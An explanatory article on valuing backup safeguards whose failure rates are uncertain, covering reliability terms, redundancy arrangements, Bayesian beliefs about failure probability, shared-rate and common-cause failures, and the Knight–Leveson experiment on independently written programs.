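# How to price backup safeguards whose failure rate is uncertain

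## The purchase decision and its terms

A safeguard is any device, procedure or program meant to stop a dangerous event from causing harm. Examples include emergency shutdown systems in chemical plants and, from Rausand's *System Reliability Theory*, automatic train stops and car airbags. A filter that blocks dangerous requests to an AI system does the same kind of job. No safeguard works every time, so owners often add a backup, a further safeguard that can prevent the harm when the first one fails. Decision analysis, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, can be used to work out what a backup is worth. Its worth depends on how often danger arises, how likely the protection is to fail when it does, and how much a failure costs.

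The owner of a single safeguard can leave it alone and accept the risk, buy a backup (most simply a second copy), or pay more for an assured capability, which is an option whose performance is well established or can be restored at will. The Department of the Army's *Reliability/Availability of Electrical & Mechanical Systems for Command, Control, Communications, Computer, Intelligence* (2007) gives managers of US military command centres nearly the same options: add redundant units, improve maintenance, or install more reliable parts. The Army's engineers recommend duplication mainly where other ways of improving the item have run out or cost more than a copy. Comparing the price of a better item with that of a copy requires some terms from reliability engineering.

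### Demands, failure probabilities and failure rates

A demand is an occasion on which the safeguard has to work, such as the moment when the pressure passes a relief valve's set limit. The failure probability, p, is the chance that the safeguard fails on one demand. *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook for the Norwegian oil industry, treats p as an average. This makes sense because the chance of a hidden failure is lowest just after a test and climbs until the next one. A valve that seizes while idle, for example, looks sound until somebody tests it or the pressure rises.

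A failure rate per hour measures something else, namely how often the safeguard breaks, whether or not anybody needs it at the time. For a single safeguard, Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, convert the rate into a failure probability with the formula

p ≈ λτ / 2,

where λ is the hourly rate of hidden dangerous failures and τ is the number of hours between tests. The division by two is there because a failure falls, on average, midway between two tests and stays hidden for half the interval.

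In *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions (SIFs)*, Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025) consider a safeguard made of a pressure sensor, a logic unit and a valve. They assume 1, 0.1 and 3 hidden failures per million hours for the three parts, hypothetical values which they say are close to those in a Norwegian data handbook. The chain therefore has 4.1 hidden failures per million hours. If the owner tests it every 4,878 hours, a little under seven months, it has a p of about 0.01. Testing every 488 hours, or about every 20 days, reduces p to 0.001. More frequent testing can therefore substitute for better hardware up to a point, but Lundteigen and colleagues warn that testing many times a year wears the equipment and disrupts operations.

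Tests also miss some faults. Hauge and colleagues describe a gas detector that technicians test by feeding gas through a special port, so the test cannot detect blocked main ports. They add a separate term to the failure probability for faults that only a real demand will expose, and the p that matters to a buyer includes those faults.

Which measure to use depends on how often demands come. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which writes the main standards in this field, separates low-demand safeguards, which face at most one demand a year, from high-demand ones and from those that work continuously. It recommends the failure probability per demand for low-demand safeguards and the hourly rate for continuous ones, and permits either for high-demand ones. The measures differ because a broken safeguard that faces rare demands does no harm until the next demand arrives, while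 any break in one that works continuously may lead straight to an accident. The IEC also grades safeguards into bands called safety integrity levels. For low-demand safeguards, level 1 covers a p from 0.1 down to 0.01, and level 2 covers 0.01 down to 0.001.

The degradation rate is how fast p rises as the safeguard ages. If p climbs steadily from 0.01 to 0.02 over ten years, the degradation rate is 0.001 a year. This differs from the climb between tests, which a successful test resets. A safeguard can have a constant hourly failure rate and no degradation. The Army's engineers note that electronic parts often behave this way, while gears and bearings often do not.

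### Forms of redundancy

Engineers arrange backups in a few standard ways, defined in *How can you evaluate reliability from the "bottom-up"*, a page in the statistics handbook of NIST, the US standards institute. In a parallel arrangement, all units run and any one is enough. In a standby arrangement, the spare stays off until it has to replace a failed unit. In a k-out-of-n arrangement, the system works as long as at least k of its n units do.

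With two units running, protection fails only if both fail. If the failures are independent, meaning that one unit's failure doesn't make the other's more likely, the chance that both fail is p × p, where p is each unit's chance of failing. In a Department of the Army example, one chain of components has a 0.0247 chance of failing within ten hours, while two such chains side by side have a 0.0006 chance of both failing, about a fortieth as much. But the second chain doubles the expected number of component failures that need repair, from 2,500 to 5,000 per million hours.

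A spare on standby ages less, but something has to detect the failure and switch the spare on. In *A Redundancy Notebook*, written for the US Air Force, Klion (1977) derives the average life of each arrangement without repairs. If one unit lasts 1,000 hours on average, two running together last 1,500, and a unit with a standby spare lasts 2,000 if the switch never fails. For an imperfect switch, Klion's formula is 1/λ + 1/(λ + λ₀), where λ is a unit's failure rate, λ₀ is the switch's, and a broken switch leaves one unit still working. If the switch fails as often as the units do, the average life drops to 1,500 hours, the same as running both units together.

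Buyers who compare these average lifetimes when they mean to compare failure probabilities will badly undervalue backups. By Klion's formula, ten units running together last on average only about 2.9 times as long as one. But a safeguard that is regularly tested and repaired only has to work when it is needed, and a second copy can reduce the probability of failure at that moment from 0.01 to 0.0001.

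The k-out-of-n arrangement gives up some of this protection. An exercise from Auburn University compares two systems of four units, each unit with a 0.05 chance of failing. If one working unit is enough, the system fails with probability 0.00000625. If two must work, it fails when three units fail, and the probability is 0.00048125, which is 77 times higher. Sometimes the owner has to require more than one working unit, as when one pump cannot move enough water. In other cases the owner accepts the loss of protection to avoid false alarms. If either of two detectors can shut a plant down, one faulty detector can do so by mistake. Requiring two out of three to agree prevents this.

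The price of a backup should account for false alarms. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Demand Modes and Performance Measures for Reliability*, describe a railway signalling system that trips for no reason. Staff must then direct the trains by hand, and a tired or hurried person may send two trains onto the same stretch of track. The Department of the Army also includes weight, floor space, design time and unscheduled repairs in the costs of a backup.

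Adding a second copy of a component is also not always better than using one more reliable component. In one of the Army's examples, two parallel units have an average life of 750 hours each. Without repairs, there is a 46% chance that at least one of them lasts 1,000 hours, compared with 61% for a single unit with an average life of 2,000 hours. The duplicated part remained the weakest in the system.

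### The expected-loss rule and the break-even price

Lundteigen and Rausand multiply the demand rate by the failure probability to get the frequency of hazardous events. If there is a second, independent layer of protection, they also multiply by its failure probability. Lundteigen and colleagues apply this to a drum that collects waste gas on its way to a flare. Pressure in the drum reaches the danger point twice a year. An instrumented valve should then open, and if it does not, a mechanical element should open at a slightly higher pressure. They set a limit of one hazardous event in 10,000 years and find that the instrumented valve may fail on at most 5 demands in 1,000. That figure implies that the mechanical element fails once in 100 demands, since 2 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year.

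Safety engineers usually work in this direction. They fix a tolerable frequency and derive the p that the safeguard must reach. A buyer who wants a price instead multiplies the frequency by the money at stake:

expected yearly loss = demands per year × chance that every safeguard fails × loss.

The value of a new safeguard is the expected loss that it removes. The break-even price is the most that a safeguard can cost before its cost exceeds the expected loss it prevents:

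break-even price per year = demands per year × loss × (chance of failure before − chance of failure after).

Prices and losses must cover the same period, so the owner spreads the purchase cost over the safeguard's life and adds the yearly cost of upkeep and false alarms.

### A plant with one demand in ten years

A hypothetical plant faces one dangerous demand every ten years on average and loses $1 billion if its protection fails. If it has a single safeguard that fails on demand with probability p, its expected annual loss is 0.1 × $1 billion × p, or $100 million × p.

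Suppose the owner knows that p is 0.01. The expected loss is then $1 million a year, because the plant would suffer the billion-dollar loss about once in 1,000 years on average. With two independent copies, the chance that both fail is 0.0001 and the expected loss is $10,000 a year, so the second copy is worth up to $990,000 a year. A third copy would cut the expected loss to $100 a year, so it is worth at most $9,900 a year, a hundredth as much as the second.

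The owner can keep the one safeguard at no extra cost, add a second copy for $300,000 a year, or pay $600,000 a year to replace the safeguard with an assured one whose p is known to be 0.001.

| Option | Price per year | Chance that protection fails on a demand | Expected loss per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the one safeguard | $0 | 0.01 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Add a second copy | $300,000 | 0.0001 | $10,000 | $310,000 |
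| Replace with the assured safeguard | $600,000 | 0.001 | $100,000 | $700,000 |

Both purchases prevent more expected loss than they cost. The assured safeguard prevents $900,000 of expected loss a year and costs $600,000. But the second copy is cheaper and, on these numbers, a tenth as likely to let a disaster through. The assured safeguard would have to be priced at $210,000 a year to match the second copy on total cost.

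The calculation uses the same p for every day of the year, which is a slight simplification. If hidden failures build up between tests and the owner tests both copies on the same day, both are least reliable just before the next test. Lundteigen and Rausand point out that multiplying the two averages then understates the chance that both copies fail. Their formula gives (λτ)²/3, or 0.000133, instead of (λτ/2)², or 0.0001. This raises the pair's expected loss from $10,000 to about $13,300 a year, which does not change the choice.

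Two other assumptions matter far more. The first is that the owner knows p. Hauge and colleagues observe that equipment makers often predict failure rates that are a tenth or less of what operators have seen in practice. The second is that the copies fail independently. The Department of the Army warns that engineers who assume independence where it is absent will overstate reliability. The estimated benefit of the second copy depends on both assumptions, because the example gets the pair's failure probability of 0.0001 by squaring 0.01, not by measurement.

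## Failure rates known only within a range

So far the plant's owner has treated p as known to be 0.01. In practice, an owner has some test records, failure figures for similar equipment and the opinions of a few engineers, which together only narrow p to a range. The width of that range affects the value of a second copy and the value of a third copy in opposite directions.

### Chance and ignorance

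Even if the failure rate p is known to be exactly 0.01, nobody can tell whether the safeguard will work on the next demand. Risk analysts call this element of chance aleatory uncertainty, and they call ignorance of p itself epistemic uncertainty. Testing can reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatory uncertainty.

Borgonovo and Smith, in *Composite Multilinearity, Epistemic Uncertainty and Risk Achievement Worth*, examine when an analyst can use a single best estimate of each failure probability in a risk model and still get the right expected risk. Each estimate has to be the mean of the analyst's distribution for that probability, each failure probability has to depend on its own unknown quantity, and learning about one of these quantities must not change the analyst's beliefs about the others. Two copies of the same safeguard break these conditions because their failure probabilities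 depend on the same unknown quantity.

Over a long period, ignorance can matter more than chance. Ge, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Reliability Optimization for Series Systems under Uncertain Component Reliability*, study manufacturers who sell machines with a service contract and pay a penalty if downtime exceeds an agreed limit. For one component, the variance of total downtime over a period T is

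r²(μT + σ²T²),

where r is the repair time per failure, μ is the mean failure rate and σ is the standard deviation of the manufacturer's belief about that rate. The μT term comes from chance and grows in proportion to time. The σ²T² term comes from ignorance and grows with the square of time, since bad luck tends to average out over a long contract while a bad design stays bad. Ge and colleagues conclude that a manufacturer who ignores both kinds of uncertainty can end up with huge life-cycle costs. The simplest calculation uses expected downtime as if it were certain, so it predicts no penalty at all whenever the expected figure falls below the limit.

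### From a test record to a belief about p

The owner can use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of different values of p from a test record. The owner assigns a starting probability to each possible value, multiplies it by the chance that this value would have produced the record, and rescales the results to add up to one.

Analysts often describe the belief with a beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose height at p is proportional to

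p^(a−1) × (1−p)^(b−1).

A beta distribution with parameters a and b has mean a/(a + b). After k failures in n trials, Bayes' rule gives another beta distribution, with a + k in place of a and b + n − k in place of b. So a acts like a count of past failures and b like a count of past successes, and the starting belief has the same weight as a + b trials.

*Bounds on survival probability given mean probability of failure per demand* (Strigini and Wright, 2014) compares two systems with beliefs of this form. One has a = 1.1 and b = 9.9, which gives a mean of 0.1 and the weight of 11 trials. The other has a = 20 and b = 380, which gives a mean of 0.05 and the weight of 400 trials. If each system then passes 100 tests without a failure, the first mean falls to 1.1/111, or about 0.01, and the second only to 20/500, or 0.04. The first system now has the lower mean because the initial belief about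 it was vaguer, so the tests changed it more.

In this illustration, the plant's owner has a rougher belief about p: a 40% chance that it is 0.001, 30% that it is 0.01, 20% that it is 0.03 and 10% that it is 0.1. The mean is 0.0194, almost double the earlier figure of 0.01, even though the owner thinks it 70% likely that p is 0.01 or less. Just over half of the mean comes from the 10% chance that p is 0.1. The table applies Bayes' rule to two possible records.

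| Value of p | Starting belief | After 50 tests without a failure | After a failure on a single demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 40% | 62.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.01 | 30% | 29.9% | 15.5% |
| 0.03 | 20% | 7.2% | 30.9% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 0.1% | 51.5% |
| Mean of p | 0.0194 | 0.0059 | 0.0624 |

Fifty clean tests almost rule out the worst case, since a safeguard with a failure rate of 0.1 would pass all fifty only about once in 194 attempts. They do much less to distinguish between low failure rates. A safeguard with a failure rate of 0.001 passes all fifty tests 95% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.0001 passes them 99.5% of the time, so a clean record gives the owner little reason to favor one rate over the other.

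The owner also can't come to believe a value that the starting belief excludes. The belief in the table gives no probability to values below 0.001, so the mean will stay at or above 0.001 however many tests the safeguard passes. Strigini and Wright point out that, in the extreme case, an owner who is certain of a single value will never change it, whatever the record.

A clean test record can also mislead. The gas detector with a special test port would pass every test even while dirt blocked its main ports. This simple form of Bayes' rule applies only if the tests resemble real demands and p stays the same throughout testing.

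### Two copies with the same unknown p

Suppose the owner adds a second copy of the safeguard, and that the copies fail independently at whatever the true p turns out to be. For any given p the chance that both fail is p². The owner doesn't know p and so has to average p² over the belief:

E[p²] = 0.4 × 0.001² + 0.3 × 0.01² + 0.2 × 0.03² + 0.1 × 0.1² = 0.00121,

where E means the average over the belief. Squaring the mean gives a different answer, 0.0194² = 0.000376. The true chance of a double failure is 3.2 times as high. It is bound to be higher, because

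E[p²] = (E[p])² + variance of p,

and the variance is positive whenever the owner has any doubt about p.

The last column of the table shows where the extra risk comes from. Before any demand, the owner puts the chance that a copy fails at 0.0194. If the first copy fails, the second is physically unaffected, but the owner has learned that this make is probably a poor one and now puts the chance that the second fails too at 0.0624. Multiplying 0.0194 by 0.0624 gives 0.00121 again.

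This is the effect of a shared unknown rate, meaning uncertainty about p that applies to every copy at once. Nuclear engineers call it state-of-knowledge correlation. *Model Sensitivity Analysis for the Effect of State-of-Knowledge Correlation* (Song and Kim, 2023) traces it to *Pitfalls in risk calculations* (Apostolakis and Kaplan, 1981). The correlation is common in nuclear plants because individual components fail so rarely that analysts have to pool the records of similar ones and give them all the same estimate, so an error in that estimate affects all of them.

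Song and Kim measure the effect by the ratio of E[pⁿ] to (E[p])ⁿ for n copies. If the belief is lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of p follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ratio is

e^(n(n−1)σ²/2).

In one case they plot, the belief's 95th percentile is ten times its median. By their formula, squaring the mean then understates the chance of a double failure by a factor of about 7, and cubing it understates the chance of a triple failure by a factor of about 357. For a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance, the factor is still about 7 for two copies but only about 94 for three. The estimate for a third copy therefore depends heavily on the shape of the belief at high values of p, where the owner probably has the least data.

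The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, tells plant operators how to handle uncertain failure rates in risk models that draw thousands of random values for each uncertain input. On each run, the model should draw one failure rate and use it for every component whose estimate comes from the same data. If it draws a separate rate for each component, it will understate both the average risk and the uncertainty around it, and may drop some accident sequences because they look too rare to matter. The NRC warns against confusing this shared uncertainty with common-cause failure, where one event or defect disables several components. A risk model needs to account for each separately.

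The plant's expected yearly loss is $100 million times the chance that all its protection fails, so its owner can work out what each extra copy is worth.

| Copies | Chance that all fail, from the mean | Chance that all fail, with a shared unknown p | Yearly worth of the last copy, from the mean | Yearly worth of the last copy, with a shared unknown p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0194 | 0.0194 | – | – |
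| 2 | 0.000376 | 0.00121 | $1,902,000 | $1,819,000 |
| 3 | 0.0000073 | 0.000106 | $37,000 | $110,000 |

Sharing an unknown p lowers the value of the second copy by about 4% and triples the value of the third. The second copy protects less well than it seemed to, which leaves more risk for a third to reduce. An owner who can buy a third copy for $80,000 a year should do so on this second calculation, though not on the first.

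The pair of copies is also no longer more reliable than the assured safeguard. When the owner knew that p was 0.01, the pair was ten times as reliable, but now it fails on 0.00121 of demands, slightly more often than the assured safeguard at 0.001. With the second copy priced at $300,000 a year, the owner's total yearly cost is about $421,000, still well below the $700,000 for the assured safeguard.

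None of this applies if the uncertainty is about differences between individual units. Strigini and Wright give the example of components that the owner picks at random from a production line whose range of quality is known. One component's failure is no evidence about the next, so the owner can multiply the means. With real equipment, some of the uncertainty is probably about the design, which all copies share, and some about the individual unit.

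### When the mean is too pessimistic

Uncertainty about p has the opposite effect when a single safeguard must survive many demands. Strigini and Wright, of City University in London, prove that treating the mean of p as its true value never overstates the chance of surviving a series of demands without a failure, provided that p stays constant and the demands are independent.

The correct way to find the chance that the safeguard survives fifty demands is to calculate it for each value of p and then average the results, weighted by the plant's belief. The chance is 95% if p is 0.001, 61% if it is 0.01, 22% if it is 0.03 and 0.5% if it is 0.1. The weighted average is 61%. Using the mean value of p instead gives (1 − 0.0194)^50, or 38%.

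The mean is misleading here because it counts failures that would never happen to an owner who stops after the first disaster. Over fifty demands, it implies 0.97 failures on average. More than half of that average comes from the case where p is 0.1, in which the safeguard would fail about five times if it stayed in service, but this owner would suffer only the first failure.

Both results follow from Jensen's inequality. When a function curves upward, its average over several inputs is higher than its value at the average input. The chance that two copies both fail, p², curves upward, and so does the chance that one copy survives fifty demands, (1 − p)^50. Uncertainty about p therefore raises both chances above what the mean failure rate implies, which makes the pair more dangerous and the single safeguard safer.

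Both effects apply when an owner puts a pair of copies through fifty demands. Squaring the mean failure rate gives the pair a 98.1% chance of survival. Averaging properly over the owner's belief about that rate gives 95.0%, so the chance of disaster is 5.0% rather than 1.9%. Strigini and Wright show that for two components in parallel, using the mean for each is a safe assumption only if the pair's chance of survival is below about 60%, and few owners would buy a pair that unreliable.

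Using the mean is cautious if the owner averages the failure probability of the pair as a whole. That mean is 0.00121, and treating it as the pair's true failure probability gives a survival chance of 94.1%, slightly below the correct 95.0%. The mistake is to average p for each copy and then combine the averages.

The City University result makes little difference to the prices in this example. However uncertain p is, the expected number of failures is the number of demands times the mean of p. The single safeguard's expected loss of $1.94 million a year is therefore correct if the owner rebuilds the plant after each disaster and keeps the same safeguard. If the first disaster closes the plant for good, the figure is a little too high. Over thirty years and three demands, the chance of a disaster is 5.5%, while a calculation using only the mean gives 5.7%.

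The result matters more for systems that face many demands, where it can reverse a ranking. Strigini and Wright compare a system whose p is almost certainly 0.0001 with another that is 99% likely to be perfect and 1% likely to fail every time. The second has a mean p a hundred times as high, yet it has about a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 demands, compared with 90.5% for the first.

This makes it hard to say what a cautious estimate is. Strigini and Wright describe a regulator who accepts a company's mean estimate but, to be prudent, insists on a wide range of uncertainty around it. For a single safeguard, this lowers the predicted lifetime risk, the opposite of what the regulator wanted. For a pair of copies with a shared unknown p, it usually raises the predicted risk.

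### How much testing can show

If the true p equals some target value x, a safeguard passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − x)ⁿ. Once that probability falls to 1%, a clean record gives 99% confidence, in the classical statistical sense, that p is below x. The number of tests required is

n = ln(0.01) / ln(1 − x).

Showing that p is below 0.01 takes 459 tests without a failure. Showing that it is below 0.001 takes about 4,600, and below 0.0001 about 46,000. If the safeguard fails even once, the owner needs more tests. The plant faces one real demand every ten years, so 46,000 real demands would take 460,000 years, and nearly all the evidence would have to come from simulated demands.

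Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reach a similar limit for systems that run continuously. If an observer starts with no useful knowledge and watches a system run without failing, there is an even chance that it will run for at least as long again before its first failure. Somebody who wants an even chance of a billion failure-free hours therefore has to observe a billion failure-free hours first, which would take more than 100,000 years on one machine. Civil aviation uses a target this strict, fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. In another of their examples, the target is a million hours but the tester can run the system for only a thousand. The tester can then be confident of reaching the target only if they were already confident before the test, because the test adds almost no evidence.

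The limit still applies when faults are fixed as they appear. Littlewood and Strigini follow the testing of a military-style command and control system from its 40th failure to its 130th. The total testing time rose almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, probably because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. In data from some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and then the earlier record no longer describes the system in use.

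A developer's good reputation is limited evidence that its next system will succeed. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and the observer knew nothing about the method beforehand, the chance that the next one succeeds is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, the next system still has a one in twelve chance of falling short. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is optimistic, because the next system is rarely very similar to the previous ones. They find that combining a good development record with a long test without failures raises confidence, but not dramatically.

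Butler and Finelli made a similar argument in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), which Ladkin (2005) cites alongside Littlewood and Strigini. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC's main safety standard highly recommends statistical testing of software at safety integrity level 4, the strictest level, but also states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

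The limit applies to very small values of p. An owner who only needs p to be below 0.01 can show this with a few hundred tests, which may be practical. If 459 tests on each of two different safeguards show that both are below 0.01, multiplying the two rates to reach 0.0001 assumes that the safeguards fail independently, and the 918 tests provide no evidence of that. Littlewood and Strigini note that measuring the dependence directly would mean testing the combined system, which brings back the original problem of showing a very small p by testing.

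### The objection that the starting belief is arbitrary

Bayes' rule requires a starting belief, and a critic can reasonably ask where the plant owner's 40, 30, 20 and 10% came from. The choice can change the result a good deal. After fifty clean tests, the owner's mean for p is 0.0059. If the owner had started by treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally likely, the mean would be 1/52, or about 0.019.

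One option is to use conservative Bayesian methods, in which the owner states only what he or she is prepared to defend and the analyst finds the worst belief consistent with it. Strigini and Wright mention research that turns such partial statements into a pessimistic mean. Suppose the owner will say only that p has a 70% chance of being 0.01 or less. The worst belief then puts 70% on exactly 0.01 and 30% on a safeguard that always fails. Its mean is 0.307, which no owner could use to set a sensible price.

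Test evidence tightens the bound a great deal. After fifty clean tests, the safeguard can't be one that always fails. The worst case now puts the remaining 30% of the probability at a p of about 0.032, which is high enough to raise the mean substantially and low enough to have a one in five chance of passing all fifty tests. The resulting mean of 0.0127 is the highest that any belief consistent with the owner's statement can give. It is about twice the 0.0059 from the full belief, which seems a moderate increase in exchange for avoiding three numbers that nobody can defend. The worst belief is different for a pair of copies, so the analyst has to repeat the search for that case. The bound on the chance of a double failure is about 0.00023, whereas squaring 0.0127 would give only 0.00016.

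The owner can also run the calculation over a range of beliefs and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the plant's engineers can't agree on the probability that p is 0.1, and their estimates run from 5% to 20%, with the other three values keeping their relative weights. The second copy is then worth between $1.4 million and $2.6 million a year, so the owner should buy it at $300,000 whichever estimate is right. The third copy is worth between $67,000 and $198,000, so whether to buy it at $100,000 depends on the estimate. Fifty tests without a failure would almost remove the disagreement, because the mean of p would then be between 0.0058 and 0.0060 for every belief in the range.

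The range should also include some very high values of p. Strigini and Wright recall that the first Ariane 5 rocket had a design fault that made its loss on launch certain, and they argue that a belief about any complex system must give some probability to a very high p. Suppose the plant's owner gives a 1% probability to a design fault that makes every copy fail on every demand, and scales down the other probabilities to fit. The pair's expected loss rises from $121,000 to about $1.12 million a year, and extra copies would barely reduce it. The pair then costs $1.42 million a year in total, about twice the $700,000 for the assured safeguard. If the safeguard passed one realistic test, that would rule out the fault and make the pair the cheaper choice again.

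## Backups that fail together

The plant's expected loss of $121,000 a year with two copies assumes that the copies fail independently. But a flood, a power cut, or a technician who sets both copies wrongly can make them fail together, which is called a common-cause failure. Allowing for such failures can more than double the expected loss, and it affects whether the owner should buy another copy or a different kind of safeguard.

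### One event or one bad make

When the copies share an unknown failure rate p, the only link between them is the owner's ignorance of p. If the owner knew p, one copy's failure would be no reason to worry about the other. A common cause links the copies physically, so one copy's failure would be a reason to worry about the other even if the owner knew p.

Apostolakis (1975), in *The Effect of a Certain Class of Potential Common Mode Failures*, gives the example of an aircraft engine that explodes and disables the engine beside it. The explosion is a common cause of both failures. If both engines had the same weak design but broke down on different days, the problem would be a shared unknown failure rate.

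Either way, one failure makes another more likely. Under the owner's belief about p, with no common causes, the second copy fails on 6.2% of the demands on which the first fails. If the owner instead knew that p was 0.0194 and a tenth of all failures had a common cause, the figure would be 11.6%. Tests on a single copy narrow the range for p, but they don't show how many of its failures would also have disabled a second copy.

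### The beta factor

A simple way to price common causes is the beta factor, β, which is the share of a safeguard's failures that also disable its copies. Suppose each copy fails on a demand with probability p. A common cause then disables both copies with probability βp. Each copy also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p, and the chance that both do so on the same demand is ((1 − β)p)². Adding the two gives

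pair failure = βp + ((1 − β)p)².

The sum slightly overstates the risk because it counts some very rare demands twice. If p is known to be 0.01 and β is 0.1, the pair fails on 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081 of demands. That is almost eleven times the rate of 0.0001 for independent copies, and common causes account for 93% of the pair's failures.

The plant's owner doesn't know p, so each term has to be averaged over the owner's belief. The first term needs only the mean of p, and the second needs the mean of p²:

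0.1 × 0.0194 + 0.81 × 0.00121 = 0.00194 + 0.00098 = 0.00292.

The pair's expected loss, $100 million times the chance of failure, is about $292,000 a year, compared with $121,000 when β is zero. Common causes account for $194,000 of the $292,000. With n identical copies, the second term becomes ((1 − β)p)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first term doesn't change, so adding identical copies doesn't reduce the $194,000.

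With the second copy priced at $300,000 a year, the pair still costs less in total than the assured safeguard, at $592,000 against $700,000. The assured safeguard becomes cheaper once β exceeds about 0.16.

Apostolakis uses an earlier engineer's figures for the protection channels of a nuclear reactor to show how quickly common causes dominate. Each channel fails from its own causes 0.1 times a year, an event that disables all of them happens 0.01 times a year, and operators test the channels every tenth of a year. The chance that separate failures disable every channel between tests is about 1 in 10,000 with two channels, 1 in a million with three and 1 in 100 million with four. The chance of the common event is 1 in 1,000 however many channels there are, so common causes already dominate with two. These figures imply a beta factor of about 0.09.

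A more recent reactor model shows a similar pattern. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures in High Safety-significant Safety-related Digital Instrumentation* (2022) gives a failure probability of about 4.3 in a million for the standard model of an older two-channel shutdown system, where hardware failures with a common cause are the main concern. A four-channel digital design only halves that probability. The comparison is rough because the technology changed along with the number of channels, but if the channels failed independently, doubling their number would have reduced the probability far more.

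The model's weak point is the value of β. Apostolakis says that analysts have to estimate the rate of common failures mainly by engineering judgment, because records from similar plants can't rule out a new kind of failure unique to the plant being studied. A single β is also a simplification. The formulas in the 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) use separate common-cause factors for faults that the equipment detects, faults that it doesn't, and faults that remain after an incomplete test. The basic model also assumes that a common cause disables every copy. A real fire might destroy only two copies out of three, which would make the third worth more than the model predicts.

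### Whether to buy a third copy

Both kinds of dependence make the pair less safe than it first appears, but they have opposite effects on the value of a third copy.

| What the owner assumes | Expected yearly loss with two copies | Expected yearly loss with three copies | Yearly worth of the third copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| p known to be 0.0194, β = 0 | $38,000 | $700 | $37,000 |
| p known to be 0.0194, β = 0.1 | $224,000 | $195,000 | $30,000 |
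| p uncertain, β = 0 | $121,000 | $11,000 | $110,000 |
| p uncertain, β = 0.1 | $292,000 | $202,000 | $90,000 |

In the second row, common causes raise the pair's expected loss almost sixfold, yet a third copy is worth less than in the first row because it can't prevent the failures that make up most of the loss. In the third row, the loss comes mostly from the chance that the make is poor. A third copy still helps there, because even a poor make works on most demands.

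An owner who can buy a third copy for $80,000 a year should therefore decline if common causes are the only problem, and buy it if the only problem is uncertainty about p. If both problems are present, the third copy is worth $90,000 a year, so the owner should buy it.

The owner could also spend the money on reducing β. Halving it to 0.05 would lower the pair's expected loss from $292,000 to $206,000 a year, saving almost as much as the third copy. Apostolakis lists the usual ways to reduce β: putting the copies in separate places, using different types of equipment, monitoring the danger by more than one method, and having a second person check the first person's work.

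### Why different designs still share failures

Using different equipment is called design diversity. Two identical programs will fail on the same inputs, so a second copy gives no protection against errors in the code. In N-version programming, separate teams write N programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system acts on the majority result. If the programs failed independently, the system could be far more reliable than any one of them.

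A model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985 explains why programs written independently need not fail independently. Some demands are harder to handle than others. Let θ be the chance that a newly written program fails on a particular demand. Two teams working separately both fail on that demand with probability θ², and averaging over all demands gives

chance that both fail = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ.

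This has the same form as the formula for a shared unknown p, but here the variance is between demands and would remain even if the owner knew every failure rate exactly. Suppose a tenth of demands are hard, and each program fails on 10% of those and never on the rest. Each program then has a p of 0.01. Two programs both fail on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of demands, ten times the 0.0001 that independence would imply.

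Littlewood and Miller later extended the model to teams that work by different methods, so that a demand can be hard for one team and easy for the other. The variance is then replaced by a covariance, which measures how far the same demands are hard for both:

chance that both fail = mean of θ for A × mean of θ for B + covariance of the two.

If the demands that are hard for method A are never hard for method B, the covariance is negative, and in the example the two programs never fail together. So a diverse pair can, in principle, fail together less often than independent programs would. Littlewood and Rushby (2011), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, note that the extended model shows benefits under quite plausible assumptions but doesn't help measure them for a particular system.

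### The Knight–Leveson experiment

The best-known test of independence is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs to the same specification, nine at one university and eighteen at the other. Each program had to determine from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases before it entered the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

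The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.0007. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, about ten times as many as expected if the programs failed independently. Eight programs failed at once on two of the cases. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independent failures at the 99% confidence level.

The students' mistakes help explain the result. Several programs had to check whether three points lay on a straight line, and more than one programmer remembered the case where the angle is zero but forgot the case where it is 180 degrees. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited numerical precision. Knight and Leveson didn't think the specification caused these shared mistakes.

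Diversity still helped. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson report an average failure rate of 0.00004 for three programs with majority voting, about a seventeenth of the rate for one program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.000001.

The counts also give a rough estimate of β. An average pair of programs failed together on 13 of the million cases, while an average program failed on 702. So when one program failed, a second program also failed about 2% of the time.

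The reply was to Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. They argued that the programs were small classroom exercises with too little testing, and that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also said their own results were different. In a UCLA experiment with six programs, the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of those faults was identical.

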